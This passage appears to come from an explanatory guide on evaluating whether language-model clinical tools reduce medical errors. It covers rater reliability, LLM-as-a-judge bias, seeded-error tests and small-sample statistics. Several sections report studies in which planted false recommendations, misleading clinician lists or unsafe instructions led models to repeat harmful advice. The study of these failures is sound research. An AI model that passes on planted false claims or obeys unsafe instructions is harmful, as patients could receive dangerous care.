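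Even a careful procedure leaves a lot of random disagreement between reviewers. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large study of English hospitals, used trained reviewers, a standard form and expert advice, and still reported only moderate reliability. Such disagreement matters less for an error rate than for a verdict on one case, because it partly averages out over many cases. A review by Manaseki-Holland et al. estimates that 200 to 300 record reviews per hospital could be enough to tell hospitals apart. But averaging does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share.

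### Grading how serious an error is

The last step is to grade how serious each error is. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about breast cancer patients' records. The best model was 95.3% accurate, but 2.9% of its outputs contained clinically significant errors, which made up more than half of its mistakes. Another model with the same accuracy might have made only harmless mistakes.

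Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed grading scheme in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. Either error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and otherwise "minor". A clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

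| | Number | Rate | Major | Major errors per note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 (44%) | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 (17%) | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up over three-quarters of all major errors. The hallucination and omission rates also have different denominators. The omission rate is based on the transcript, which contains greetings and small talk that no note should include, and these lower the rate. The notes had about nine omissions for every hallucination.

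For major errors, the framework adds a second grading, adapted from safety assessments of medical devices. It combines the error's likely consequence, from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several people, with how often it occurs, from under 1% of notes to over 90%. A rare error that could kill someone is therefore not hidden in an average with common trivial ones.

Other researchers could use the scheme, but the published rates deserve some caution. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the first prompts. Outside doctors did the initial marking for £5 a note, but two of the authors reviewed all the annotations and scored their impact. The main text gives no measure of agreement between the doctors. The paper also states that its best prompts produced fewer errors than people do, a claim based mainly on comparing 25 notes with figures from another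 team's study. When the company's own clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, they hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies of medical summaries analysed the risk to patients. It also reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Models and tasks differ, but such a wide range probably also reflects different definitions of hallucination.

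### What imperfect raters do to a result

Two numbers describe how well a group of raters detects errors. Sensitivity is the share of true errors that they mark, and specificity is the share of sound cases that they pass. If e is the true error rate, then:

measured rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts real errors that the raters caught, and the second counts sound cases that they wrongly marked. If the raters are equally good with and without the tool, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

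measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a tool reduces the true error rate from 10% to 8%, a relative reduction of 20%. The raters have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%.

| | True error rate | Errors caught | Sound cases wrongly marked | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 10% | 7.0% | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| With the tool | 8% | 5.6% | 13.8% | 19.4% |

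The true difference is 2 percentage points, but the measured difference is 1.1. The relative reduction falls from 20% to about 5% because most of the cases that the raters mark as errors are actually sound, and the tool can't reduce the number of those. A small study would almost certainly miss a reduction of that size.

Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

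For the clinic without the tool, the corrected error rate is (0.205 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.55, or 10%. Epidemiologists have long used this correction, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* reviews, to allow for imperfect screening tests. To estimate the sensitivity and specificity used in the correction, a study needs some cases with more trustworthy verdicts, perhaps from a larger panel or from recordings of the visits. The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the accuracy of those verdicts.

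### Better notes mistaken for better care

That arithmetic assumes the raters are equally accurate in both groups. They might not be, because a language-model tool can change the notes they read. A rater who finds no mention of allergies in a note can't tell whether the clinician failed to ask or failed to write down the answer, and may mark an error either way. A tool that writes the note, or prompts the clinician to complete it, removes many of these false errors without changing how anyone treats the patient.

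Suppose such a tool has no effect on care, so the true error rate stays at 10%, but fuller notes raise the raters' specificity from 85% to 90%.

| | True error rate | Errors caught | Sound cases wrongly marked | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 10% | 7% | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| With the tool | 10% | 7% | 9.0% | 16.0% |

The study would report a 22% reduction in errors even though errors had not fallen. That is four times the reduction the same kind of review found for the tool that worked.

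Fuller notes might also help reviewers spot real errors, which would raise the measured error rate with the tool, but that effect is much weaker. If 10% of cases contain errors, sound cases outnumber them nine to one. Raising reviewers' specificity by five points therefore lowers the measured error rate by 4.5 points, while raising their sensitivity by five points increases it by only half a point.

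A missing allergy history is still a record-keeping error, so a tool that fills the gap helps, but it would be a mistake to count that improvement as better diagnosis or treatment. Raters can mark "not done" and "not recorded" separately, although they will often have to guess. Recording a random sample of visits in both groups, with the patients' consent, gives a firmer answer because a second set of raters can then judge what the clinician actually did. Some errors barely depend on the note at all. For example, a pharmacy's dispensing log shows which antibiotic the patient received, however well the clinician explained the choice in the note.

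A correction based on the raters' accuracy in one group can make the estimated error rate in the other less accurate. If the researchers measure specificity only in the group without the tool and apply that 85% to both groups, the corrected error rate with the tool is (0.16 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.55, or 1.8%. A tool that did nothing would then appear to have removed 82% of errors. The researchers therefore have to measure the raters' accuracy separately in each group.

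### Language models as raters

Doctors' time is the main expense in rating, so many researchers now have a language model do it, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. Korom and colleagues used both doctors and models to rate visits in their study of AI Consult. Using a model saves a lot of doctors' time. In Kaumenova and colleagues' study, people rated 50 dialogues from each of four chatbots, while a model rated 250 from each of five, about 6,000 responses in all.

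Models used as judges often agree with experts. Across 13 health care studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) examined, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), a model judged answers to questions about patients' records and matched the majority verdict of three physicians on 96.2% of 79 items, a kappa of 0.91. The physicians' kappa with each other was only 0.57. A majority verdict is steadier than any single doctor's opinion, so the two kappas aren't comparable and don't show that the model was the better rater. The model was less reliable on the most relevant faults, agreeing with the physicians on 83% of omissions and 73% of hallucinations.

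A judge can agree with experts on most responses and still miss many of the errors. Kaumenova and colleagues compared four judges with their experts on 252 chatbot responses. The best, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with the experts on about 86% of the responses. But the figures in the paper imply that only about 40 responses were wrong, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed on about 84%. DeepSeek-R1 caught 58% of the errors and marked about 8% of the sound responses as wrong. By the formula above, a study that relied on it would measure a difference only about half as large as the true one.

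A judge's accuracy also varies with the type of error. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compared a Gemini model with a physician on 500 medical answers. Kappa was 0.76 for confident errors, but 0.44 for misread clues and 0.42 for misapplied terms. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a test in which a Claude model's kappa with human annotators dropped from 0.78 to 0.24 when it had to judge altered medical concepts. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A judge that can tell whether a note is complete may still be unable to tell whether a treatment is safe.

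Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that four models judged answers more leniently than its clinicians did, especially compared with the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 alone approved 17 of the 50 answers that this clinician had rejected. Accepting an answer when at least two of the four models approved it still let 16 through. Requiring all four to approve cut the number to about eight, but using the best single judge did the same.

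Validation needs a fair number of human-labelled cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to model judges and calculate the uncertainty that remains. In one of their examples, where the judge catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones, it takes about 200 labelled cases to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. That is still too wide to detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%.

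The warning about checking each group separately also applies to models used as judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the errors can be without such checks. Two judges marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the judges' raw marks put it 12 or 13 points behind because they were much worse at assessing the first model's answers. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened the false gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other. Studies should therefore report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group, with confidence intervals.

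### When the judge resembles the tool

Model judges can also be biased. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites work showing that models can favour longer answers, although a later study found no sign of this. If a judge does favour length, a tool that makes notes fuller will benefit both from having fewer errors wrongly flagged and from the judge's bias towards length.

Models can also favour their own output. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this bias can distort comparisons even when a judge's overall agreement with doctors looks high. In a study of error reduction, a model has shaped the work of only one of the two groups, so the bias could favour that group. If the tool and the judge come from the same developer or were trained on similar text, they may make the same medical mistakes, and the judge could approve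 an unsuitable drug that the tool recommended and the clinician prescribed.

Such a judge is most likely to miss the errors that the tool introduces, which have to be subtracted from the errors it prevents to get the net reduction. In the invented clinic in the previous section, the tool reduced errors from 80 to 68 per 1,000 prescriptions, and 16 of those 68 came from clinicians following its bad advice. A judge that shared the tool's mistaken beliefs but made no other mistakes would count only 52 errors, so the study would report a 35% reduction instead of the true 15%.

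Kaumenova and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a judge that had not generated any of the dialogues. That is a sensible minimum, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so doctors who haven't seen the tool's advice need to rate a random sample of cases from both groups. Their ratings will show how accurate the judge is overall. The sample should include cases the judge approved, because checking only the ones it flagged would not reveal the errors it missed. If the tool rarely introduces errors, the doctors should also rate extra visits in which the clinician changed a decision after reading its advice. The analysis should then weight those visits back to their true share.

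## Testing on past and invented cases

Most early studies of these tools use cases in which no patient's care is at stake. Researchers take stored records of past patients, write vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients), or deliberately add errors to records. These methods are fast, and researchers can test every tool and clinician on the same cases. The studies can measure how many errors a tool finds and, if clinicians take part, how many more the clinicians find with its help, but not how many errors the tool would prevent in a clinic.

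### Where the cases come from

Stored records contain the gaps, contradictions and outdated entries that make real care difficult. Researchers first choose the patients, ideally at random or by taking everyone who attended in a given period. They then cut each record off at the moment the clinician had to decide, because later entries can reveal the answer. For example, a later note that a patient stopped a drug after a bleed would reveal that the drug was risky. The researchers give the shortened record to the tool and, separately, to the reviewers who decide whether there was an error.

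Normand and colleagues tried to infer the right answer for each case from what happened next, instead of relying on reviewers, using the records of general practice patients in north-west England. They expected patients' drugs to change more often after a medication review that found a problem. But 30.8% of medications changed within three months of reviews coded as finding a problem, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. The team therefore had a clinician judge every case.

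Vignettes give researchers more control. To write one, they usually start with a real case, change the details that could identify the patient, and ask specialists to confirm that the case has an agreed answer. Wu and colleagues drew on 4,356 electronic requests for specialist advice at Stanford. Three physicians picked 149 candidates and rewrote details such as exact ages and laboratory values. Specialists then reviewed them, and the final set had ten cases from each of ten specialties. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made small changes to the recommendations or added missing facts. These edits made the answer key fairer but also made the cases more complete than the requests doctors had sent.

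Researchers seed errors by inserting a specified error into a correct record. They mix the altered records with correct ones so that they can count false alarms as well as misses. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, invented 100 patients with chronic kidney disease. Of these patients, 75 were missing a treatment that protects the kidneys, and the other 25 were decoys.

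Researchers can also plant errors to see whether a model passes them on. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries, such as telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, which covers the same work, reports that the nine models could repeat such claims when they appeared in realistic hospital notes. In an earlier experiment from the same medical school, reported by Medical Economics (2025), researchers planted false details in 300 invented cases, and models elaborated on them in up to 83% of cases. These experiments measure how easily a model can be misled, not how well it helps a clinician catch a mistake.

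Ong and colleagues adapted their planted errors from a Singapore hospital's databases of pharmacists' interventions and reported errors. This made the errors realistic, but it also limited the test to the kinds of errors that pharmacists already notice.

### Running a fair comparison

Researchers should fix the model version, the prompt (the instructions given to the model) and the settings before the test begins. When Wu and colleagues added instructions asking for complete advice, general-purpose models improved, but clinical tools that search medical literature got worse. A developer who tries several prompts on the test cases and reports the best result will overstate how well the tool performs on new cases.

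The test also needs repeat runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Yeh and colleagues ran every case three times on each of four models, even though they had set the models to vary as little as possible. Normand and colleagues ran their tool ten times on each patient. It repeated its first result 96.4% of the time for patients it had initially flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for those it had initially passed. A practice that relied on one run would therefore get some of its alerts and all-clears by chance.

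Cases used to test a tool must not be used to develop it. The simplest method is to divide the cases before work on the tool starts and leave one part untouched until the final test. Developers may also train later models on published cases, deliberately or not. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. To learn what cheating would look like, they gave one model the answers to the public cases and trained another on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main study showed this pattern.

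Ong and colleagues did not separate their cases in this way. They ran five models on all 40 vignettes, each with and without access to hospital guidelines and drug information. They chose the most accurate version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the extra documents, and then used the same vignettes to compare pharmacists working with and without it. A little of the best score among the ten versions was probably due to chance, so the chosen version would be likely to do somewhat worse on new cases.

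Clinicians in the comparison group need the resources they have at work. Without guidelines or reference books, they will make more errors than usual, and the tool will look more useful than it is. Wu and colleagues let their comparison group search the internet and use standard medical references, but not AI. Ong and colleagues let their pharmacists consult all their hospitals' protocols. In both studies, each clinician worked on some cases with the tool and on different ones without it, in an order that varied between clinicians. This keeps differences in skill from distorting the result and prevents clinicians from reusing remembered answers. Clinicians in both studies were unable to question the patient or phone the prescriber.

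### When errors are rare

Researchers often fill a test set with errors so that there are enough to count. This makes a tool's alerts look more trustworthy than they will be in a clinic. The share of alerts that are right, known as precision or positive predictive value, depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity, which mean the same for a tool as for raters, and on the share of records that contain an error, e:

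precision = (e × sensitivity) / [e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)]

Take a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and give it 1,000 records:

| Records with an error | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The tool is equally good in every row. In the last row, a clinician has to read more than five false alerts for each correct one, and experience with older alert systems suggests that many clinicians will stop reading them. On a test set like Yeh and colleagues', where three-quarters of the cases contain an error, 96% of the same tool's alerts would be correct.

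When errors are this rare, catching more of them barely changes the share of alerts that are right. If the tool caught all 20 errors in the last row instead of 18, 17% of its alerts would be right. Raising its specificity from 90% to 99% would help much more, cutting false alerts from 98 to about 10 and making 65% of alerts right. A developer working on rare errors should therefore give at least as much attention to the tool's performance on sound records as on faulty ones, and a test needs many sound records to measure specificity that precisely.

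Researchers can use an enriched sample and still estimate precision in ordinary care, as Normand and colleagues did. In their full sample, 94.5% of the flagged patients had a problem. To estimate precision for the wider population, they had the clinician review patients who met none of their indicators of risky prescribing, including about 50 whom the tool had flagged and about 50 whom it had passed. They then weighted the two groups by how often the tool flags such patients (46.3%) and estimated a precision of 90.2%.

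The fall was small because medication problems were common, and the researchers estimate that 41.5% of this population had one. A practice that wanted alerts only for rarer, more dangerous problems could not expect the same precision. If a problem affected 2% of patients, only about 21% of alerts would be correct, given the tool's estimated sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 92.3%.

Even that calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across groups of patients, and they often don't. The tool's specificity was 83.1% in the full sample, well below the estimate for the wider population. Two-thirds of the sample were patients with risky prescriptions or patients chosen because they were similarly complicated. The published figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged seven of the 22 problem-free patients in those groups, but only five of the 49 in the more ordinary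 group. Tidy vignettes, by contrast, are likely to make a tool's specificity look better than it would be on real records.

### Noticing a problem and knowing what to do

Normand and colleagues' study, published in December 2025, is one of the more demanding tests on real records. The researchers had access to the coded records of 2.1 million adults, and ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, inside a secure NHS computer system. After they removed 23 patients with poor data, 277 remained. The clinician judged the tool's answers in stages:

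| Result | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Had at least one problem needing action | 206 |
| ...and the tool flagged the patient | 206 |
| ...and identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| ...and proposed the right action | 71 |
| Had no such problem | 71 |
| ...and the tool passed the patient | 59 |

The tool's sensitivity was 100% by the usual definition, but it was completely right for only 71 of the 206 patients with a problem, about a third. The figure for all patients is higher, at 46.9%, because it also counts the 59 patients whom the tool correctly left alone.

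Of the 178 failures the researchers counted in 148 patients, only 14% were factual errors, such as repeatedly mistaking the ingredients of a heart drug called Monomil XL. The rest came from poor judgement about the patient or about how care works. One woman was taking a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of the same blood-pressure drug because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The tool treated this as a duplicate and advised stopping one of them, although its prompt included the fact that doctors often combine tablets this way. It also recommended restarting all four heart drugs that had been stopped nine months earlier for a frail 80-year-old.

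A clinician judged how much harm each piece of faulty advice would do if someone followed it without checking. Nearly half would do no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm, and one piece could have caused severe harm. These ratings are opinions about likely harm, and most decisions in the task concern long-term drugs and seldom have immediate consequences.

The clinician reviewing the tool's answers saw them before giving a verdict, which probably raised the agreement between the two. The researchers calculated that a second run of the tool would match its first yes-or-no answers for about 88% of patients, yet the clinician agreed with the first run for nearly 96%. The tool and the clinician also saw only coded entries, so a doctor's free-text notes may have explained some apparent problems.

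The study's most useful finding for error reduction is that ordinary care had left many apparent problems for a tool to find. The study also gives a rough idea of how often this tool's advice is right or wrong. But no general practitioner saw the advice, so the study does not show how often doctors would follow the good suggestions or the bad ones, and net error reduction depends on both.

### Measuring potential harm in written advice

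Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, measures harm more systematically. The researchers counted an error as severe only if every physician who rated the action judged its potential harm severe. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature, the share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Every model did worse on 1,000 altered versions of the cases, in which the researchers had changed details that should not affect the advice.

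The rates describe errors in advice, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates of real clinical events. A language model graded the answers. Its grades agreed well with physicians' grades, but it often counted an action as missing when an answer implied the action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. A tool with a severe error rate of 3% is probably safer to consult than one with a rate of 24%, but a clinic cannot calculate from the difference how many errors it would avoid by switching.

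The main NOHARM score combines the share of a system's recommendations that experts considered appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the system covered. The score falls if advice is harmful or incomplete. The team gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these produced a stable ranking of models. Nothing in the study shows that a severe error causes 24 times as much injury as a mild one, so a 10% improvement in the score doesn't necessarily mean 10% less harm.

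### Giving the tool to clinicians

A test comes closer to measuring error reduction when clinicians make the decisions. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study, each of the 101 American physicians wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two with conventional resources, two with a chatbot running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The 606 plans were graded in the same way as the models' answers. Physicians scored higher on average in both conditions that allowed AI. The score penalises both harmful and missing recommendations, so it reflects at least some of the errors the chatbot may have introduced.

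The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used the chatbot sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. The researchers calculate that if physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the chatbot did. This is only an estimate, since nobody in the study worked that way, and in practice a doctor who adopted every suggestion would also adopt any bad ones.

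The difference was larger when the researchers compared physicians who had used the chatbot with those who had not. This is less reliable than comparing physicians by the condition the researchers had assigned them to, because those who chose to use the chatbot may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

These cases also came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The study compares generalists with and without a chatbot, before they hear from a specialist. In a clinic where a specialist replies the next day, some errors in the unaided plans would never reach the patient. The chatbot might help more in a clinic where patients wait months for an appointment.

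Ong and colleagues planted 91 errors in 40 invented cases. An expert panel had rated 29 of the errors as capable of serious harm. Six pharmacists looked for the errors with and without the tool, reviewing seven or eight cases in an hour and a half. The scoring was stricter than checking whether a tool raised an alert. To get credit, a pharmacist had to name the drug and the problem, and recommend an acceptable remedy that did not put the patient at risk.

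The pharmacists found more of the errors with the tool than without it, though the difference could have been due to chance. The problems they reported were also slightly more likely to be real (57% with the tool, 52% without). But they did worse on wrong doses when they used the tool. This may be the most informative result, because it suggests that the tool's bad advice persuaded some pharmacists to change a correct answer. The researchers point out that dosing rules vary between countries and institutions, and the model they chose had no access to the hospital's rules.

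The cases also contained unusually many errors, roughly one for every six medication orders, whereas Avery found about one for every 20 prescribed items in English general practice. Pharmacists who know that a test contains many errors will probably search harder than they would in routine work. The study shows that a pharmacist and a model together may find more planted errors than either alone. It does not show whether prescribers would accept the corrections or how the pair would perform when nearly every order is correct.

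People who cite a study can leave out such qualifications. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, a review published in August 2026, describes the experiment twice in one paragraph and gives the gain of about 32% both times. It also describes the model alone as worse than the pharmacists, although the chosen model found 51% of the errors and the pharmacists found 46%.

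### The same model under different conditions

A result from stored cases applies to the conditions of the test, including the documents the model could read and what the clinician had already written. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, varied the documents. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and the researchers counted these as high-risk errors. They also counted harmful errors that a model made confidently, meaning that it gave much the same answer when asked repeatedly. The averages for five of the six conditions were:

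| What the model received | Correct | High-risk errors | Confident harmful errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from a simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

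Replacing the simple search with the multi-step one raised accuracy by two points, but high-risk errors rose slightly and confident errors returned to their level without any search. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the more dangerous version. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by less than two points but increased high-risk errors by about a third.

The paper's title slightly overstates the case, since accuracy and safety improved together in the largest change, when the models received a correct explanation. No clinic can supply such an explanation, because the clinician who wrote it already knew the answer. The useful finding is that accuracy and safety don't change in proportion. The test condition also explained far more of the variation in high-risk errors than the model family did (45% against 8%), so a hospital that connects the same model to different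 documents can't assume that a published result will hold.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how different clinician input affected 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records. Each model read the case first alone, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they read the case alone. Some of this gain probably came from copying the list. When the list left out the right diagnosis and proposed poor next steps, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often.

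Individual models differed widely from the average. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points after reading the misleading list, while Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting lost none. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the listed next steps that could have led to a patient's death, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

Software that checks a clinician's work can prevent an error only when the clinician has made one, and in those visits the notes are likely to contain the mistaken reasoning as well. A test that gives the model just the symptoms and laboratory results may therefore overstate how many errors the model will catch. In a seeded-error study, researchers can plant the clinician's faulty explanation along with the wrong prescription. Lopez and colleagues wrote their misleading lists for the experiment, so real mistakes may be more or less persuasive, but the test is cheap to run and developers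 have little excuse for leaving it out.

### Fewer model errors, but not fewer medical errors

In a study reported in September 2026, a team led by researchers at Mount Sinai gave 20 language models instructions that conflicted with patient safety and asked them to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). Adding a short reminder to check or escalate unsafe requests cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a relative fall of 39%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

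The reminder reduced the models' errors. It would reduce medical errors only if someone gave a model an unsafe instruction in real care, the model's choice affected what happened to the patient, and nobody else stopped it. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and staff catch half of the model's harmful choices. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 would be unsafe, and about eight harmful choices would reach patients without the reminder and about five with it. That is still a 39% relative reduction, but it amounts to roughly three fewer errors per 100,000 requests. If unsafe requests were ten times as common, the reminder would prevent about 33. The experiment can't show which figure is closer, because the researchers supplied the unsafe instructions themselves.

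The test compared the model with the reminder to the same model without it, so the result can't show whether a clinic using either version would make fewer errors than one using no model.

The study produced more than ten million outputs from 601 cases. Of those cases, 501 were variations on 50 templates, and the other 100 came from a database of hospital records. So much repetition shows precisely how these models handle these cases, but shows little about how they handle other kinds. According to Nordqvist, the paper states that it is a proof of concept and does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems. That description is fair, and the reminder is easy enough to add that it is worth testing in a real product.

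### How few tests use real patients

Normand and colleagues cite a systematic review by Bedi and colleagues, published in January 2025, which found that only 5% of studies of language models in health care used data from real patients. Most of the studies relied on exam questions or invented cases. Normand and colleagues also cite a later review of 39 benchmarks, by Gong and colleagues, which found that high scores on tests of medical knowledge did not translate into equal clinical competence.

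The evidence on medication safety was even thinner. According to Normand and colleagues, *A Scoping Review on Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Liu, Ong and colleagues, 2025) found only one study that had evaluated a system in a real clinical setting. The review concluded that it was unclear whether such systems reduce harm from medicines. Several of its authors also worked on the Singapore experiment with invented cases, which came out the same year.

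These counts are somewhat old, and newer studies such as the NHS one have added real records. But a study can use real patient data without observing any care. When Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult in working clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 visits in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning, and found that clinicians had fully followed the advice in 195.

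## What small samples can and cannot show

Many early studies test a tool on a few dozen or a few hundred cases. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, found that 35% had inadequate samples and that most asked the model each question only once. A single case can prove that a tool is capable of a dangerous mistake, but far more cases are needed to estimate how often it makes one, or whether clinicians make fewer mistakes with its help.

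### When a study finds no errors

If a developer reviews 100 of a tool's answers and finds no errors, the tool's error rate could still be above zero, because it might have failed on the next case. But the developer can calculate the highest error rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of finding no errors in 100 answers.

Let p be the true error rate. The chance that one case is clean is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

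(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a study finds no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/n, because any higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of finding none. This rule of three works well for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons at a time when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

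| Clean cases | Highest error rate they allow |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

One company has advertised an error rate "under 1 in 100,000". Supporting that claim requires about 300,000 cases with no errors. If reviewers find one error, the upper confidence limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases reviewed, and the same claim requires about 474,000 cases.

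*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) describes a hypothetical hospital that moves low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack to beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3%, which few hospitals would accept for patients they had classed as low-risk.

The rule also assumes that reviewers would have noticed every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the limit must be divided by 0.7. Finding no errors in 100 cases is then consistent with an error rate as high as 4.3%, and the 300,000 cases needed become nearly 430,000.

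A run without errors also doesn't show that the tool prevented any. Avery found severe errors in one in 550 prescribed items. At that rate, a random sample of 100 items would have an 83% chance of containing no severe errors even without the tool.

### Twelve errors against eight

Suppose reviewers find errors in 12 of 100 records from the month before a clinic introduces a tool, and in 8 of 100 records of other patients from the month after. The error rate has apparently fallen by a third. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

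difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

= 0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100)

= 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0423

= 0.04 ± 0.083

The interval runs from a fall of 12.3 percentage points to a rise of 4.3. The same calculation for the ratio of the two rates gives a range from a 72% reduction to a 56% increase. The records are compatible with a tool that removes most errors and with one that adds errors, so they don't show whether the tool works. The interval also accounts only for chance, and leaves out the uncertainty that a change of staff or a flu outbreak between the two months would add.

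This formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests of language models. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model makes no mistakes, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. For 12 errors against 8, a version built from Wilson intervals gives almost the same range as above, from a fall of 12.7 points to a rise of 4.6.

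A small study can detect a very large effect, but it will estimate the size of that effect imprecisely. *Impact of a dual-prevention nursing risk-management system on in-hospital adverse events*, which did not involve a language model, compared two groups of 60 patients. Adverse events occurred in 19 patients under ordinary care and 7 under the new system. The rate was 20 percentage points lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7 to 34.3, so preventing an adverse event in one patient might require using the system for as few as 3 patients or as many as 18.

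The calculation is different when researchers run the same stored cases with and without a tool. A fall from 12 errors to 8 could mean that the tool fixed four errors and introduced none, or that it fixed ten and introduced six new ones. The second result is much weaker evidence that the tool reduces errors, and it is more worrying. Revising a prompt also commonly corrects some answers while making others wrong. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested revised prompts on 49 legal questions. The number of correct answers changed by only one for each of two models, but between 13 and 17 individual answers switched between right and wrong.

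### When cases are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each case adds fresh information. Cases that share a source add less. The design effect measures how much less:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

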